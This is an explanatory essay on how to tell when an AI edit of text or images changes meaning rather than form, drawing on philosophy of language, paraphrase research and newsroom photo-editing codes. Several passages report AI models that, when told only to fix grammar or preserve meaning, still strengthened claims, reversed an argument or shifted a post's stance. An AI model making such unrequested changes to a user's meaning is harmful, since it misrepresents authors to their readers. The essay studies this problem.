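# Measuring when an AI edit changes meaning rather than just form

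## AI editing tools and the line between form and meaning

AI editing tools take a text, picture or recording that already exists and return a changed version of it. Some fix spelling, some rewrite a clumsy paragraph, some brighten a dark photograph or delete a stranger from the background. Companies usually offer them on the promise that only the form changes and the message stays. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it kept that promise, as one sentence and two edits of it make clear:

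- Original: "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in some patients."
- Edit A: "The drug reduces the risk of stroke in patients."
- Edit B: "In some patients, stroke risk may be lowered by the medicine."

Edit A drops "may" and "some" and adjusts the verb to fit, which makes the claim much stronger. "May" was a hedge, a word that weakens a claim, and "some" limited the benefit to part of the patients. A doctor who reads only Edit A would think that the drug works in patients generally. The edit has changed the author's commitment, which is how certain, general and precise a claim the author is bound to. Edit B replaces "drug" with "medicine" and "reduce" with "lower", makes the verb passive and moves the end of the sentence to the front. Few words stay in place, but the author is still committed to a possible benefit for some patients.

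Photographs have the same two cases. Brightening a whole picture changes nearly every pixel, but a viewer still sees the same people in the same place. Removing one person may change only a few percent of the pixels, yet it gives the viewer a false idea of who was there. News editors make roughly the same distinction.

Edits like these are now ordinary. The share of US adults who told YouGov they never used AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 54% in April 2026, according to *AI Usage* (2026), and has since fallen to 51%, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*. The share who write with AI at least weekly has risen from 12% to 17% since August 2025. In the April poll, 31% had used AI to create or edit images, though the question did not separate the two. Among people who write with AI, 45% had used it to reword particular sentences and 32% to revise whole documents. YouGov's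 *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 56% of British workers who use AI on the job have it edit or check text they wrote themselves.

OpenAI reports in *From asking to doing* (2026) that more than a billion people worldwide use ChatGPT and that writing is among its leading uses. It is less clear how much of that writing reaches the public. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran a detector over 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. The detector looks for pages that AI wrote or substantially edited, so it probably doesn't count pages that AI edited only lightly.

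### The parts of an edit

Every edit involves an original, an instruction, an output and an audience.

The original is the text, image or recording before the AI edit. Nobody can check an edit without the original, which is a problem when a tool overwrites the draft.

The instruction is whatever the user asked for, either by typing it or by pressing a button. It can be very exact. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025), a study of AI use in schools, set out seven instructions, each allowing more change than the last. The lightest allows corrections to spelling and grammar and forbids any other change to wording or style. A broader one lets the model reorder and rephrase within paragraphs but not add content, and the broadest has the model expand the essay to complete it. Real requests are seldom this exact. The student prompts in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) include "Make this sentence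 better" and "make it shorter and more concise". One student, evidently unhappy with a result, wrote "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better". That student noticed that the verb had inflated the claim, which many people would miss.

Users can still correct the text an AI tool returns, though they may not do so often. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for them from their rating, their bullet points or their own paragraph, and the researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. The paragraphs may already have been right, or people may accept small differences when the prose reads well.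 The 23% figure alone can't settle which.

The audience reads or looks at the output, usually without seeing the original. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) give an invented but familiar example in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. Someone drafts the post "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students" and clicks "Improve my post". The tool returns a call to "embrace the potential of AI" and revolutionize education for every student. The writer finds this version more engaging and publishes it. The writer's followers have no way to know that the original said "might".

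What counts as meaning therefore depends partly on what the audience needs. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) studied messages that language models had rewritten into fluent, courteous prose, and measured how well a reader could still judge how hostile, rude or distressed the sender was. When half of the senders polished their messages, a ranking by toxicity found 73% of hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished. Retraining the reader on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, because messages of very different hostility had become nearly the same text. The polished message is fine for a colleague who wants to know when the meeting starts, but it no longer contains what a moderator looking for threats needs. So a meaning-preserving edit is one that leaves unchanged what the original tells its audience,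 judged for a stated purpose.

### The main types of tool

| Tool | What the user expects | How meaning can change |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Correct spelling, agreement and punctuation | An ambiguous sentence comes back with only one of its readings |
| Polishing | Smoother, more professional prose | Hedges, doubt or anger disappear |
| Paraphrase | The same content in new words | A near-synonym is broader or stronger than the old word |
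| Simplification | Easier words and shorter sentences | Conditions and exceptions drop out |
| Summary | The main points only | The selection shifts the emphasis |
| Denoising | Less grain in a picture, less hiss in a recording | Faint real detail goes out with the noise |
| Upscaling | A larger, sharper picture | The added detail is a guess |
| Object removal | A clean background | The scene loses a fact, and the filling is invented |
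| Portrait retouching | Better skin and light | The face looks younger, or like someone else's |

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) describes a similar scheme, common in research on revision, that first divides edits by whether they preserve or change meaning. Fixes to grammar, spelling and formatting count as preserving it. New information, factual corrections and simplification count as changing it, though many users would think of simplification as a matter of style. Treating simplification as a change in meaning seems right for the drug sentence, because someone simplifying it might well begin by cutting "may" and "some".

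A scheme of this kind classifies what an editor was trying to do but can't establish what a tool did, and the two have diverged further as tools have changed. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) points out that earlier writing aids applied rule-based corrections, whereas current systems work probabilistically and at the level of meaning, rephrasing text and compressing or elaborating content.

A filter, the older kind of photo-editing tool, applies a fixed rule. A simple brightening filter, for example, multiplies the value of every pixel by the same number, say 1.2, so anyone can work out beforehand what it will do to a given pixel. A generative editor takes the original and an instruction as input and produces new words or new pixels. Even the parts that match the original have been reproduced by the model, and small departures can appear anywhere, including places the user never mentioned. Developers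 can limit these changes. The method in *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) uses a mask to hold the rest of the picture to the original while the model works on the relevant region. However, when the model shifts the layout, the result can look like two photographs stitched together.

### Amount, meaning and truth

People often run together three questions about an edit: how much changed, whether the meaning changed, and whether the result is true.

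The amount of editing is the easiest thing to measure. Lan and colleagues define an edit as the insertion, deletion or substitution of a piece of text, with a well-formed expression before and after, as when "She died from an illness" becomes "She died in 1949 from an illness". A program can count these operations by matching strings of characters, but it can miss a paraphrase or fail to recognise a passage that has only moved. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how much AI editing a text has undergone by combining how far the edits spread with how strongly they alter the affected words. In its tests of the writing assistant Grammarly, the command "Fix any mistakes" barely changed the scores, while "Paraphrase it" altered the affected words much more. The combined score also follows a plain count of changed words fairly closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement).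 It is therefore useful for a teacher who wants to know how heavily a student relied on AI, but unsuitable for the drug sentence, where the heavier edit is the harmless one.

A single word can change the meaning of a sentence. In *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of student essays with their revisions, one writer added "mainland" to a sentence, which excluded some special administrative regions from the claim. The annotators classed the edit as a revision of content, even though it looks like a touch-up, because it made the claim more specific.

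One way to detect such changes automatically is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, so that similar texts lie close together. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) embedded essays before and after revision and used the distance between the two embeddings as a measure of how much the meaning had changed.

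One statement entails another if the first cannot be true without the second also being true. The original drug sentence does not entail Edit A, because a drug that might help some patients may not help patients in general.

An AI judge is a language model or a vision-language model (which also takes images) that a tester uses to decide whether an edit preserved meaning. It can answer with a yes or no, a score or a written explanation, and its answer can be wrong.

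None of these methods determines whether the output is true. If a large trial later showed that the drug lowers stroke risk in every kind of patient, Edit A would be accurate, but it would still not be what the author wrote or had evidence for at the time. An editing tool can also improve the wording of a false statement while preserving its meaning. If it corrects a wrong date without telling the user, it has changed the meaning. Some users will welcome that correction, but a historian transcribing a letter or a lawyer tidying a witness statement would not.

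### Requested and unrequested changes

An unrequested change is any difference between the original and the output that the user did not ask for in the instruction. Image editing by instruction is usually defined as changing the picture as told while preserving "content outside the intended change", in the words of *Pixels or Code?* (2026). *Rethinking Where to Edit* gives examples from an image editor that noticeably altered a fox in one picture and a woman's appearance in another, though neither instruction concerned them.

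Text has worse cases. Abdulhai and colleagues had language models revise student essays about self-driving cars, and in one condition told them to fix the grammar and leave the content alone. One student had concluded that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for such cars. The model, a version of Claude Haiku, dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which no longer supports the student's conclusion. The main experiment also gave the models an expert's written feedback on each draft, and some of the rewriting may have been an attempt to act on it. But that feedback is unlikely to have asked the model to reverse the student's reasoning.

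Telling a model to preserve meaning does not reliably stop it from changing the meaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models that instruction with human-written posts on contested topics. The models still shifted the posts' stance, or position on the question, and on most topics the shifts were consistently in one direction.

Whether the user requested an edit is separate from whether it changed the meaning. A user who asks for a more confident tone is asking the tool to state claims more strongly, so deleting "may" fulfills the request even though it changes the meaning. If a tool replaces "big" with "large" without being asked, hardly anyone will mind. Unrequested changes of meaning are the troublesome ones, because the user has no reason to look for them.

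Some recent tests of image editors therefore score carrying out the request separately from preserving the rest of the picture. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge that works through a checklist for each picture and gives a score for each. In one example, an editor made a pair of boots silver but failed to change a ceramic ornament as well. It scored 5 out of 5 for preservation and 2 for the request. *VibeEdit* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question for preservation: did the editor avoid adding, removing, moving or recolouring anything unrelated to the instruction?

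The preservation score means little on its own, since an editor that returns the original untouched would get a perfect score. He and colleagues saw a mild form of this in one open model, which kept pictures largely intact on tasks involving actions and interactions but often left the requested change incomplete. *ACEdit* (2026) counts unrequested changes after ten edits in a row and also reports how well the editor followed its instructions, so readers can tell when an editor made few unrequested changes only because it skipped the requested ones.

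It is sometimes unclear which changes a request covers. Some changes are necessary even though the request doesn't mention them. For example, changing "patient" to "patients" also requires changing the verb. *Pixels or Code?* puts these dependent updates in a separate category, between the requested edit and the content that should stay the same. When an instruction remakes an entire picture, comparing the result with the original no longer separates unintended changes from necessary ones, as *ACEdit* acknowledges. "Make this sentence better" creates the same difficulty in text, so a tester has to decide what the user can reasonably have meant before counting any change as unrequested.

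## What it means for two texts to say the same thing

After working out which changes the user asked for, a tester still has to decide whether the other changes altered the meaning. That depends on what counts as part of a sentence's meaning, which philosophers and linguists have argued about for well over a century. The possible answers are easiest to see in pairs of sentences that differ in one respect.

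### What the author claims

In each of these pairs, the edit changes the claim itself:

- Facts: "The trial enrolled 40 patients." / "The trial enrolled 400 patients."
- Certainty: "The effect may persist." / "The effect will persist."
- Quantity and scope: "Some streams carry the parasite." / "All streams carry the parasite."
- Precision: "The mineral holds roughly 1.5 percent water." / "The mineral holds exactly 1.5 percent water."
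- Cause: "People who drink coffee live longer." / "Drinking coffee makes people live longer."
- Agent: "The nurse gave the patient the wrong dose." / "The patient was given the wrong dose."

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, uses versions of the certainty, scope and precision pairs to show how an AI rewrite of scientific prose can go wrong. The change in precision is easy to overlook because the number stays the same. Changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" makes the claim more precise without any new measurement, and a mineral with 1.49 percent water fits the first wording but contradicts the second.

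People were turning correlations into causes long before AI tools did. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues of how the news covered correlational health research. When the university's press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of news stories overstated it too, compared with 18% when the release did not. (This finding is itself a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, though that seems the likeliest explanation.)

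Changing a sentence from active to passive doesn't change what it says as long as the agent stays in the sentence. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that "M gave document A to N" expresses the same thought as its passive version ending in "by M", as Sander (2019) explains in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*. Without "by M", the reader no longer learns who gave the document. A tool that makes prose more formal could easily drop the nurse from a sentence about a patient's care, and the patient's family would want to know about the nurse.

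### What the author conveys without claiming it

If an AI changes "John doesn't smoke" to "John stopped smoking", John is still a non-smoker, but the new sentence also presupposes that he used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a presupposition as information that speakers mark as taken for granted instead of making it their main point. A handout from the EGG School (2016), a linguistics summer school, gives two ways to spot one. First, the presupposition remains when the sentence is put in an "if" clause. Anyone who says "If John stopped smoking, he has saved a lot of money" still assumes that John smoked. Second, a listener can object to the presupposition with "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that John used to smoke", but the same objection to the main claim sounds odd.

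An editor can add a presupposition by changing a verb. Replacing "said" with "pointed out" in "The engineer said that the bridge was unsafe" turns a report of the engineer's opinion into a sentence that presupposes the engineer was right.

An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains how listeners work one out. They assume the speaker is cooperating, which means giving as much information as the occasion needs, having evidence for it, staying relevant and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short of this standard, they look for an unstated thought that would make sense of it.

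In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and praises only the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher must know how good the student is at philosophy and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at the subject. If a polishing tool adds "a capable and diligent student" to fill out the letter, it turns a damning reference into a mild recommendation.

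Grice thought that rewording usually leaves an implicature in place, because the implicature normally depends on what the speaker said, not how they said it. The reference letter would be just as damning if someone reworded it without adding praise. The exception is when a speaker deliberately chooses an odd form. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score". A tool that cuts wordiness will replace this with "sang", which removes the implication that the singing was dreadful.

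Frege called tone "colouring", and he counted something as part of the thought only if it could affect whether the sentence was true. "The horse came last" and "The nag came last" differ in colouring, and Speaks (2005), in *Frege's theory of sense*, quotes Frege's view that choosing between such words makes no difference to the thought. Small words can add colouring too. Someone who says "Alfred has still not come" hints that people are expecting Alfred, and an editor who cuts "still" as padding removes the hint. Cutting "It is true that" from the start of a sentence is safer. Sander argues that some of Frege's colourings communicate nothing extra, and this phrase is one of the examples.

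The last difference is in the speech act, meaning what the speaker is doing with the words. "Could you send the report by Friday?" is a request, and "Send the report by Friday" is an order, though both concern the same report and deadline. An editor shortening an email might well replace the request with the order and offend the recipient.

### The two-way entailment test

The strict test of sameness is entailment in both directions: neither text can be true unless the other is true as well.

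Entailment has to be checked in both directions. "All streams carry the parasite" entails "Some streams carry the parasite" if there are any streams, so a checker who only asked whether the edited version followed from the original would approve a change from "all" to "some". A good summary would also pass, even though nobody could reconstruct the original from it. Software can estimate entailment, but a person can also check it by hand.

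An equivalent test, often easier to use, is to look for a possible situation that one version permits and the other rules out. This test is based on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion. As Sider summarises it in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, a speaker who asserts something eliminates all the possible situations that don't fit it. The original entails the edit if the edit is true in every possible situation where the original is true, and the edit entails the original if the reverse holds. Both hold only if the two versions are true in exactly the same situations.

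An edit strengthens a claim in some respect if it rules out a situation that the original permits, and weakens it if it permits a situation that the original rules out. Changing the day of a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday does both. Kaliutau recommends searching for a situation that the original permits and the edit rules out, and notes that the checker doesn't need to know which situation actually occurred. That search catches the change from "roughly" to "exactly" but misses the removal of the nurse. Unlike the original, the passive sentence permits a situation in which a doctor gave the wrong dose, so the checker has to search in the reverse direction as well.

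One such situation is enough to fail an edit. Failing to think of one proves much less, since the checker may simply lack imagination.

The test also depends on what readers already know. As Stalnaker explains in *Indicative Conditionals*, a speaker normally distinguishes only among situations compatible with what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Grice mentions two men who say, on the same day, "Harold Wilson is a great man" and "The British Prime Minister is a great man", and leaves open whether they have said the same thing. Wilson was prime minister at the time, so a newspaper could have swapped his name for the title without misleading its readers. If an undated web page made the same swap, readers would eventually think the praise was for someone else.

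### Four hard pairs

An editor might change "He died in the factory" to "He was killed in the factory" for variety. If he was killed, he died, but he could also have died of a heart attack at his desk. The edit rules out that possibility, so both tests catch the change. They also catch the opposite edit, from "was killed" to "died", but only if the checker looks in both directions. That edit introduces nothing false, but it omits that he was killed, so readers may not think to ask about the cause.

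"She was poor and honest" and "She was poor but honest" pass both tests, since both are true whenever she is poor and honest. But the second suggests that honesty is surprising in a poor person, and many authors would be angry to find that suggestion under their name. Grice discusses a similar case with "therefore". Someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed to the idea that bravery follows from being English, but Grice declines to call the remark strictly false if it doesn't. So an edit can commit an author to something new without any test of truth detecting the change.

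Speaks lists the pair "He drove home and got drunk" and "He got drunk and drove home". If "and" merely joins two facts, each sentence entails the other, and an edit that swaps the clauses passes. Most readers, though, assume that events happened in the order they are told, which fits Grice's principle that speakers should be orderly. On that reading, the first sentence allows that he got drunk only after he reached home, and the second rules it out. The result therefore depends on whether the checker tests the literal content or what a reader would understand. The natural reading is the better choice for an editing tool, since only the second sentence suggests that he drove drunk.

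The fourth pair is a problem for the theory itself. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Suppose an AI tool modernises the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and returns "Venus is Venus". If a name just stands for an object, both sentences are true in every possible situation, so neither rules anything out and the edit passes. But the edit has replaced a discovery with a sentence that tells the reader nothing. *Assertion Revisited* deals with the original sentence by considering what the world might be like for O'Leary, who doesn't know that the two are the same. O'Leary might picture one body in the evening sky and a different one in the morning sky. Of the two sentences, only "Hesperus is Phosphorus" rules out that picture. This solves the problem, but the checker now has to consider what a reader might believe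 as well as what could be the case.

The tests do better with presuppositions. If John has never smoked, "John doesn't smoke" is true but "John stopped smoking" isn't, so the checker can find the difference. The tests can't detect differences in tone. On Frege's account, as Sander sets it out, sentences that differ only in colouring are logically equivalent, so replacing "horse" with "nag" doesn't change the situations in which a sentence is true. Orders and requests are neither true nor false, so an entailment test can't compare them. Tone, implicature and speech act therefore need separate checks.

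### The case against exact paraphrase

If even "and" and "but" differ in what they convey, perhaps every rewording changes the meaning. The argument has three premises:

1. An edit keeps the meaning of a text only if it keeps everything that the words convey.
2. Different words never convey exactly the same thing.
3. A paraphrase uses different words.

It follows that no paraphrase keeps the meaning. The third premise is true by definition, so the dispute is about the other two.

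The literary critic Cleanth Brooks defended something close to the first premise for poetry. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, he describes a poem as a structure that balances connotations and attitudes as well as meanings, and compares it to a ballet or a piece of music, which unfolds over time. A reader can extract a statement from the poem, but the statement does not preserve that structure. In a passage reproduced in Shmoop's *Cleanth Brooks Quotes*, he argues that the phrases "So wore the night" and "Thus night passed" share only "the lowest common denominator of both", and that anyone who judges the poem by such a paraphrase is judging it by something outside it.

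This is persuasive about poems. A night that "wore" sounds longer and more tiring than one that "passed". But Brooks contrasts the poet's job with that of the scientist, who analyses experience by breaking it into parts. Most of what people give to AI tools is closer to the scientist's kind of writing. For example, "The meeting has moved to room 12" doesn't balance attitudes as a poem does.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued for the second premise, and his argument covers all words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the steps. Goodman wanted to define sameness of meaning using only the things that words apply to. Two terms can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning, as "unicorn" and "centaur" do, since both apply to nothing. Goodman therefore also required that longer expressions built from the two terms apply to the same things. "Unicorn"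 and "centaur" don't meet this requirement, because a picture of a unicorn isn't a picture of a centaur.

The added condition also separates every other pair of terms, even apparently perfect synonyms such as "bachelor" and "unmarried man". The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" describes nobody, but Goodman counts it as a bachelor-description and not as an unmarried-man-description, so matching compounds of the two terms apply to different things. The same argument works for any two terms, and Goodman accepted the result that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning.

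The weak point in Goodman's argument is the rule that every compound counts equally. The bachelor phrase shows that the two terms behave differently when people talk about descriptions, but that difference doesn't matter to someone filling in a tax form. Goodman partly concedes this. Some compounds are more interesting than others, and two terms that differ only in uninteresting compounds are closer in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur" are. Likeness of meaning is then a matter of degree, so Goodman's conclusion is much less of a problem for editors than it first appears, as long as someone can say which differences are interesting.

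### Sameness for a purpose

Linguists generally don't require a paraphrase to preserve all of the original's meaning. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) collects several definitions, including De Beaugrande and Dressler's "approximate conceptual equivalence among outwardly different material". Bhagat and Hovy use the term "quasi-paraphrase" for sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, from swapping synonyms to changing tense, and conclude that which ones are useful probably depends on the application.

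Bhagat and Hovy use "approximately" broadly. They count "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as quasi-paraphrases. They also accept a version in which the buses "might accommodate" 40, and the pair "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube".

Two annotators then judged only whether examples of each operation were paraphrases. They accepted 80% of the changes to words such as "must" and "might", and 85% of the changes from active to passive or back. With ten sentences per operation and two annotators, that is a difference of one judgement in twenty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.66. People given no stated purpose apparently accept most changes in certainty, though they don't always agree on which changes to accept.

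This could make the standard arbitrary, because an editor could defend almost any change by naming a purpose it serves. Bhagat and Hovy also list "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" as a quasi-paraphrase. The sentences are interchangeable for someone collecting every article about the two companies, but a shareholder who treated them that way could lose a lot of money.

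Still, once someone has named the purpose, it determines whether two texts say the same thing, whatever the editor thinks. Another of their pairs is "Disneyland is 32 miles from here" and "Disneyland is around 30 minutes from here". A family deciding when to leave can use either sentence, but an employee claiming mileage needs the first because it gives the distance.

The main risk is that an editor picks the purpose after seeing the result. A tester can prevent this by writing down beforehand who will read the text and what they will use it for. If the author is writing for several kinds of reader, the edit has to work for each of them. The nurse and shareholder cases are clear under this standard, but some others will still be unclear. For example, a personal blog post has no official purpose, so sensible people could disagree about whether changing "slim" to "skinny" matters.

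### A checklist of layers

Naming the layers seems to help AI judges as well as people. In Kaliutau's experiment, four AI judges read rewritten passages, each with one planted change in certainty, frequency, scope or precision. A short instruction to check things such as claims, qualifications, frequency and scope reduced wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points, depending on the judge. One judge approved a passage while describing its change from "often" to "always" as "minor", but rejected it when given the instruction. Kaliutau didn't test the instruction on full paraphrases that preserved meaning, so it may also make judges reject acceptable edits.

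The ratings below are rough judgements of how much a change in each layer usually matters.

| Layer and question | Medical report | Poem | Quotation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: same names, numbers and events? | High | Some | High | High |
| Certainty: is the author as sure as before? | High | Some | High | High |
| Quantity and scope: same people, things and occasions? | High | Some | High | High |
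| Precision: as exact as before, and no more so? | High | Low | High | High |
| Cause: has "goes with" become "leads to"? | High | Low | High | Some |
| Agent: can the reader still tell who acts? | Some | Some | High | High |
| Presupposition: does the edit take anything new for granted? | High | High | High | Some |
| Implicature: would a reader still draw the same conclusions? | Some | High | High | Some |
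| Tone: same attitude and feeling? | Low | High | High | Low |
| Speech act: still a request, an order or a promise? | High | Some | High | High |

Tone has a low rating for medical reports on the assumption that the reader is a doctor. Doctors write "the patient denies drinking" as a neutral record of an answer. A patient may read the same sentence as an accusation, so a version for patients needs a stricter check on tone.

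The table is least adequate for poems. It has no separate row for rhythm or sound, and by Brooks's standard, polishing a poem turns it into a different poem.

Every layer matters in a quotation because a quotation reports the words themselves. If a trainer said "horse", then "The trainer called it a nag" is false, even though Frege would find the same thought expressed with either word. Altered quotations have led to libel cases.

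The parties to a contract can usually put up with dull or clumsy wording, but they need to know who has promised what. "The landlord shall repair the roof by 1 May" clearly obliges the landlord to make the repair. "The roof shall be repaired by 1 May" reads just as smoothly but omits who must do it, so the landlord and tenant could end up arguing about who pays.

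## Newsroom rules on altering photographs and quotations

News organisations have long had to decide which changes to a picture or a quotation matter, and many have written rules about it. These rules can be fairly strict because their purpose is narrow. A news photograph is meant to show a particular scene that was in front of the camera. According to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, the organisation's photojournalism contest rewards an "accurate and fair representation of the scene the photographer witnessed".

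An accurate picture can still be unfair. If forty people attend a rally in a large square and an editor crops out the empty paving, the crowd fills the frame. Everyone in the picture was really there, but readers will overestimate the turnout. Newsrooms still allow cropping, perhaps because every photograph leaves something out, and the photographer could have given the same impression by standing closer.

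A photograph's message also depends on its caption. A picture of a flooded street means little to readers until they know where and when the flood happened, and a wrong date misleads them even if the picture is unaltered. The Associated Press, a news agency, therefore tells its staff in *Telling the Story* to avoid generic photos that readers could mistake for pictures of the story at hand. In *Securing the Credibility of Photojournalism*, Campbell points out that manipulation can happen at almost every stage, from taking the picture to circulating it, and recommends detailed captions that fact-checkers review. Comparing the published picture with the camera file catches only some of these problems.

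### What the codes allow and forbid

Campbell (2014), in *Integrity of the Image*, found "a de facto global consensus" among media organisations that adding or removing content in news pictures is never acceptable. The organisations accept cropping, toning (adjusting brightness and contrast), and dodging and burning (lightening or darkening parts of a picture) if the changes are "minor" and not "excessive".

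The table compares five sets of rules. The code of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, comes from Revolutions in Communication, a teaching site that quotes it. The Reuters rules come mainly from *The use of Photoshop* (2015), a blog's copy of the agency's guidelines, and from the agency's explanation of them on CBS News. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* quotes the general rule of Agence France-Presse (AFP), the third of the big international agencies. The contest rules are in World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*.

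| Organisation | Allows | Forbids | Position on AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPPA | Editing that keeps content and context intact | Manipulation that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects | Rule on editing names no tools |
| AP | Cropping, dodging and burning, grayscale, normal toning, removing dust and scratches | Adding or removing elements, blurring backgrounds, removing red-eye | No generative AI to add or subtract elements; denoising and enlarging are not among the listed adjustments |
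| Reuters | Cropping, sizing, levels, colour balance, cloning out dust | Adding, deleting or moving content; excessive lightening, darkening, blurring or colour change | The ban on additions would cover generative fill; older guidelines limit ordinary sharpening |
| AFP | Editing that leaves a true picture of events | Staging or manipulation that gives a false picture of events | The general rule would apply to any tool |
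| World Press Photo | Cropping, removing dust and scratches, colour changes that leave content alone | Adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects | Limited denoising allowed; AI enlarging and generative fill forbidden |

Reuters threatens dismissal for materially altering a picture, and World Press Photo excludes the entry. The Society of Professional Journalists' code, which covers American journalism as a whole, is voluntary. Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, reports that the society is revising the code for the first time in 12 years, and that AI is the first reason.

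World Press Photo lets photographers crop out a stray arm at the edge of the frame, but they may not paint it out, even when a crop can't remove it. Both edits remove the arm, but painting it out puts something invented, such as a patch of wall, in its place. Viewers know that the world continues beyond the edge of a photograph, but they don't expect invented material inside it. For the same reason, the contest forbids copying material along a border to make a neat crop possible.

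World Press Photo also has the most detailed rules on AI. Photographers may use AI-powered enhancement if it doesn't significantly change the image as a whole, introduce new information or remove information that the camera captured. Denoising, automatic adjustments of levels and colour, and tools that select an object for local adjustment can meet that standard, within limits that the organisers and the jury set. Enlarging tools such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI automatically fail it because they add detail that the camera didn't record.

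That distinction is reasonable but less sharp than it looks. A denoiser has to separate noise from real detail, such as the texture of a coat, and a strong one may replace that texture with something smoother or more regular. Denoising and enlarging may therefore differ only in degree, which would explain why the contest leaves the limit on denoising to people.

In 2023 AP barred staff from using generative AI "to add or subtract any elements" of photos, video or audio. This clearly covers a person or a lamppost, but it is less clear whether an invented eyelash is an element. World Press Photo's phrase "new information" handles that case better. AP's audio rules let staff reduce extraneous sounds such as telephone line noise, but only if the content stays the same. By that standard, an AI tool may remove the hiss from an interview recorded in a war zone but not the distant gunfire.

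These rules assume that the photographer knows what the software did. The CNTI (2026) working group on AI in journalism notes that newsroom AI policies rarely give practical guidance for working with third-party tools. *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that The New York Times recently told contributors to avoid Photoshop 2027 for now, because some of its functions may use generative AI without making that clear.

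### Process rules and effect rules

The codes mix process rules, which forbid operations such as cloning out an object regardless of the effect on the viewer, with effect rules, which forbid results such as misleading the viewer, whatever operation produced them.

Reuters adopted an unusually pure process rule in 2015, when it told freelancers to send only pictures that their cameras had originally saved as JPEGs, according to The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015). The rule excludes pictures made from RAW files, which hold the data from the camera's sensor before the camera turns it into a finished picture and so leave the photographer more room to alter the result. Such a picture is rejected even if it matches the scene perfectly. The NPPA's ban on misleading viewers is close to a pure effect rule, since it would apply equally to changes made with a paintbrush, a crop or an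 image generator.

An older NPPA statement sets two standards for altering photographs. According to the version in iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, it is wrong to alter a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public". The same statement, as it appears in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, calls altering the editorial content "in any degree" a breach of ethics. Removing a litter bin from a picture of a handshake probably deceives nobody about anything important, but it would still breach the second standard if the bin counts as editorial content.

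Process rules usually substitute for effect rules. This is almost explicit in the Reuters guidelines, which put the harm in brackets after each ban. For example, they ban excessive lightening, darkening or blurring because it misleads the viewer "by disguising certain elements of an image".

A photographer working to a deadline can follow a ban on cloning without predicting how readers will understand the picture. An investigator can check compliance by comparing the entry with the original camera file, which World Press Photo has required since 2014 for pictures that reach the later rounds. Photographers also can't excuse a banned edit by arguing that it was harmless, which most people who make an edit sincerely believe.

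The drawback is that process rules punish some harmless edits. AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a Pulitzer Prize-winning freelancer, over one altered picture from Syria, a case that J-Source presents as an example of zero tolerance. Contreras had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a rebel fighter. The fighter, the place and the action were all real. Still, the camera showed that more than one journalist was watching the fighter, which some viewers would want to know. AP's decision seems harsh for such a small edit, but an agency that excused it would have to argue about other small edits too.

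AP's ban on removing red-eye is a better example of a process rule that gives the wrong result. Red-eye appears when a flash reflects off the back of the eye, so nobody at the scene saw red pupils. Removing it would bring the picture closer to what the photographer saw, yet AP only allows staff to make other corrections, such as removing dust from the sensor. AP's rules grew out of darkroom practice. A 1990 memo in Nieman Reports accepted only "the established norms of standard photo printing methods", and Poynter (2011) quotes a later version that still compares digital toning with darkroom work. Tradition makes the rules easy to learn, but it doesn't explain why one correction is more honest than another.

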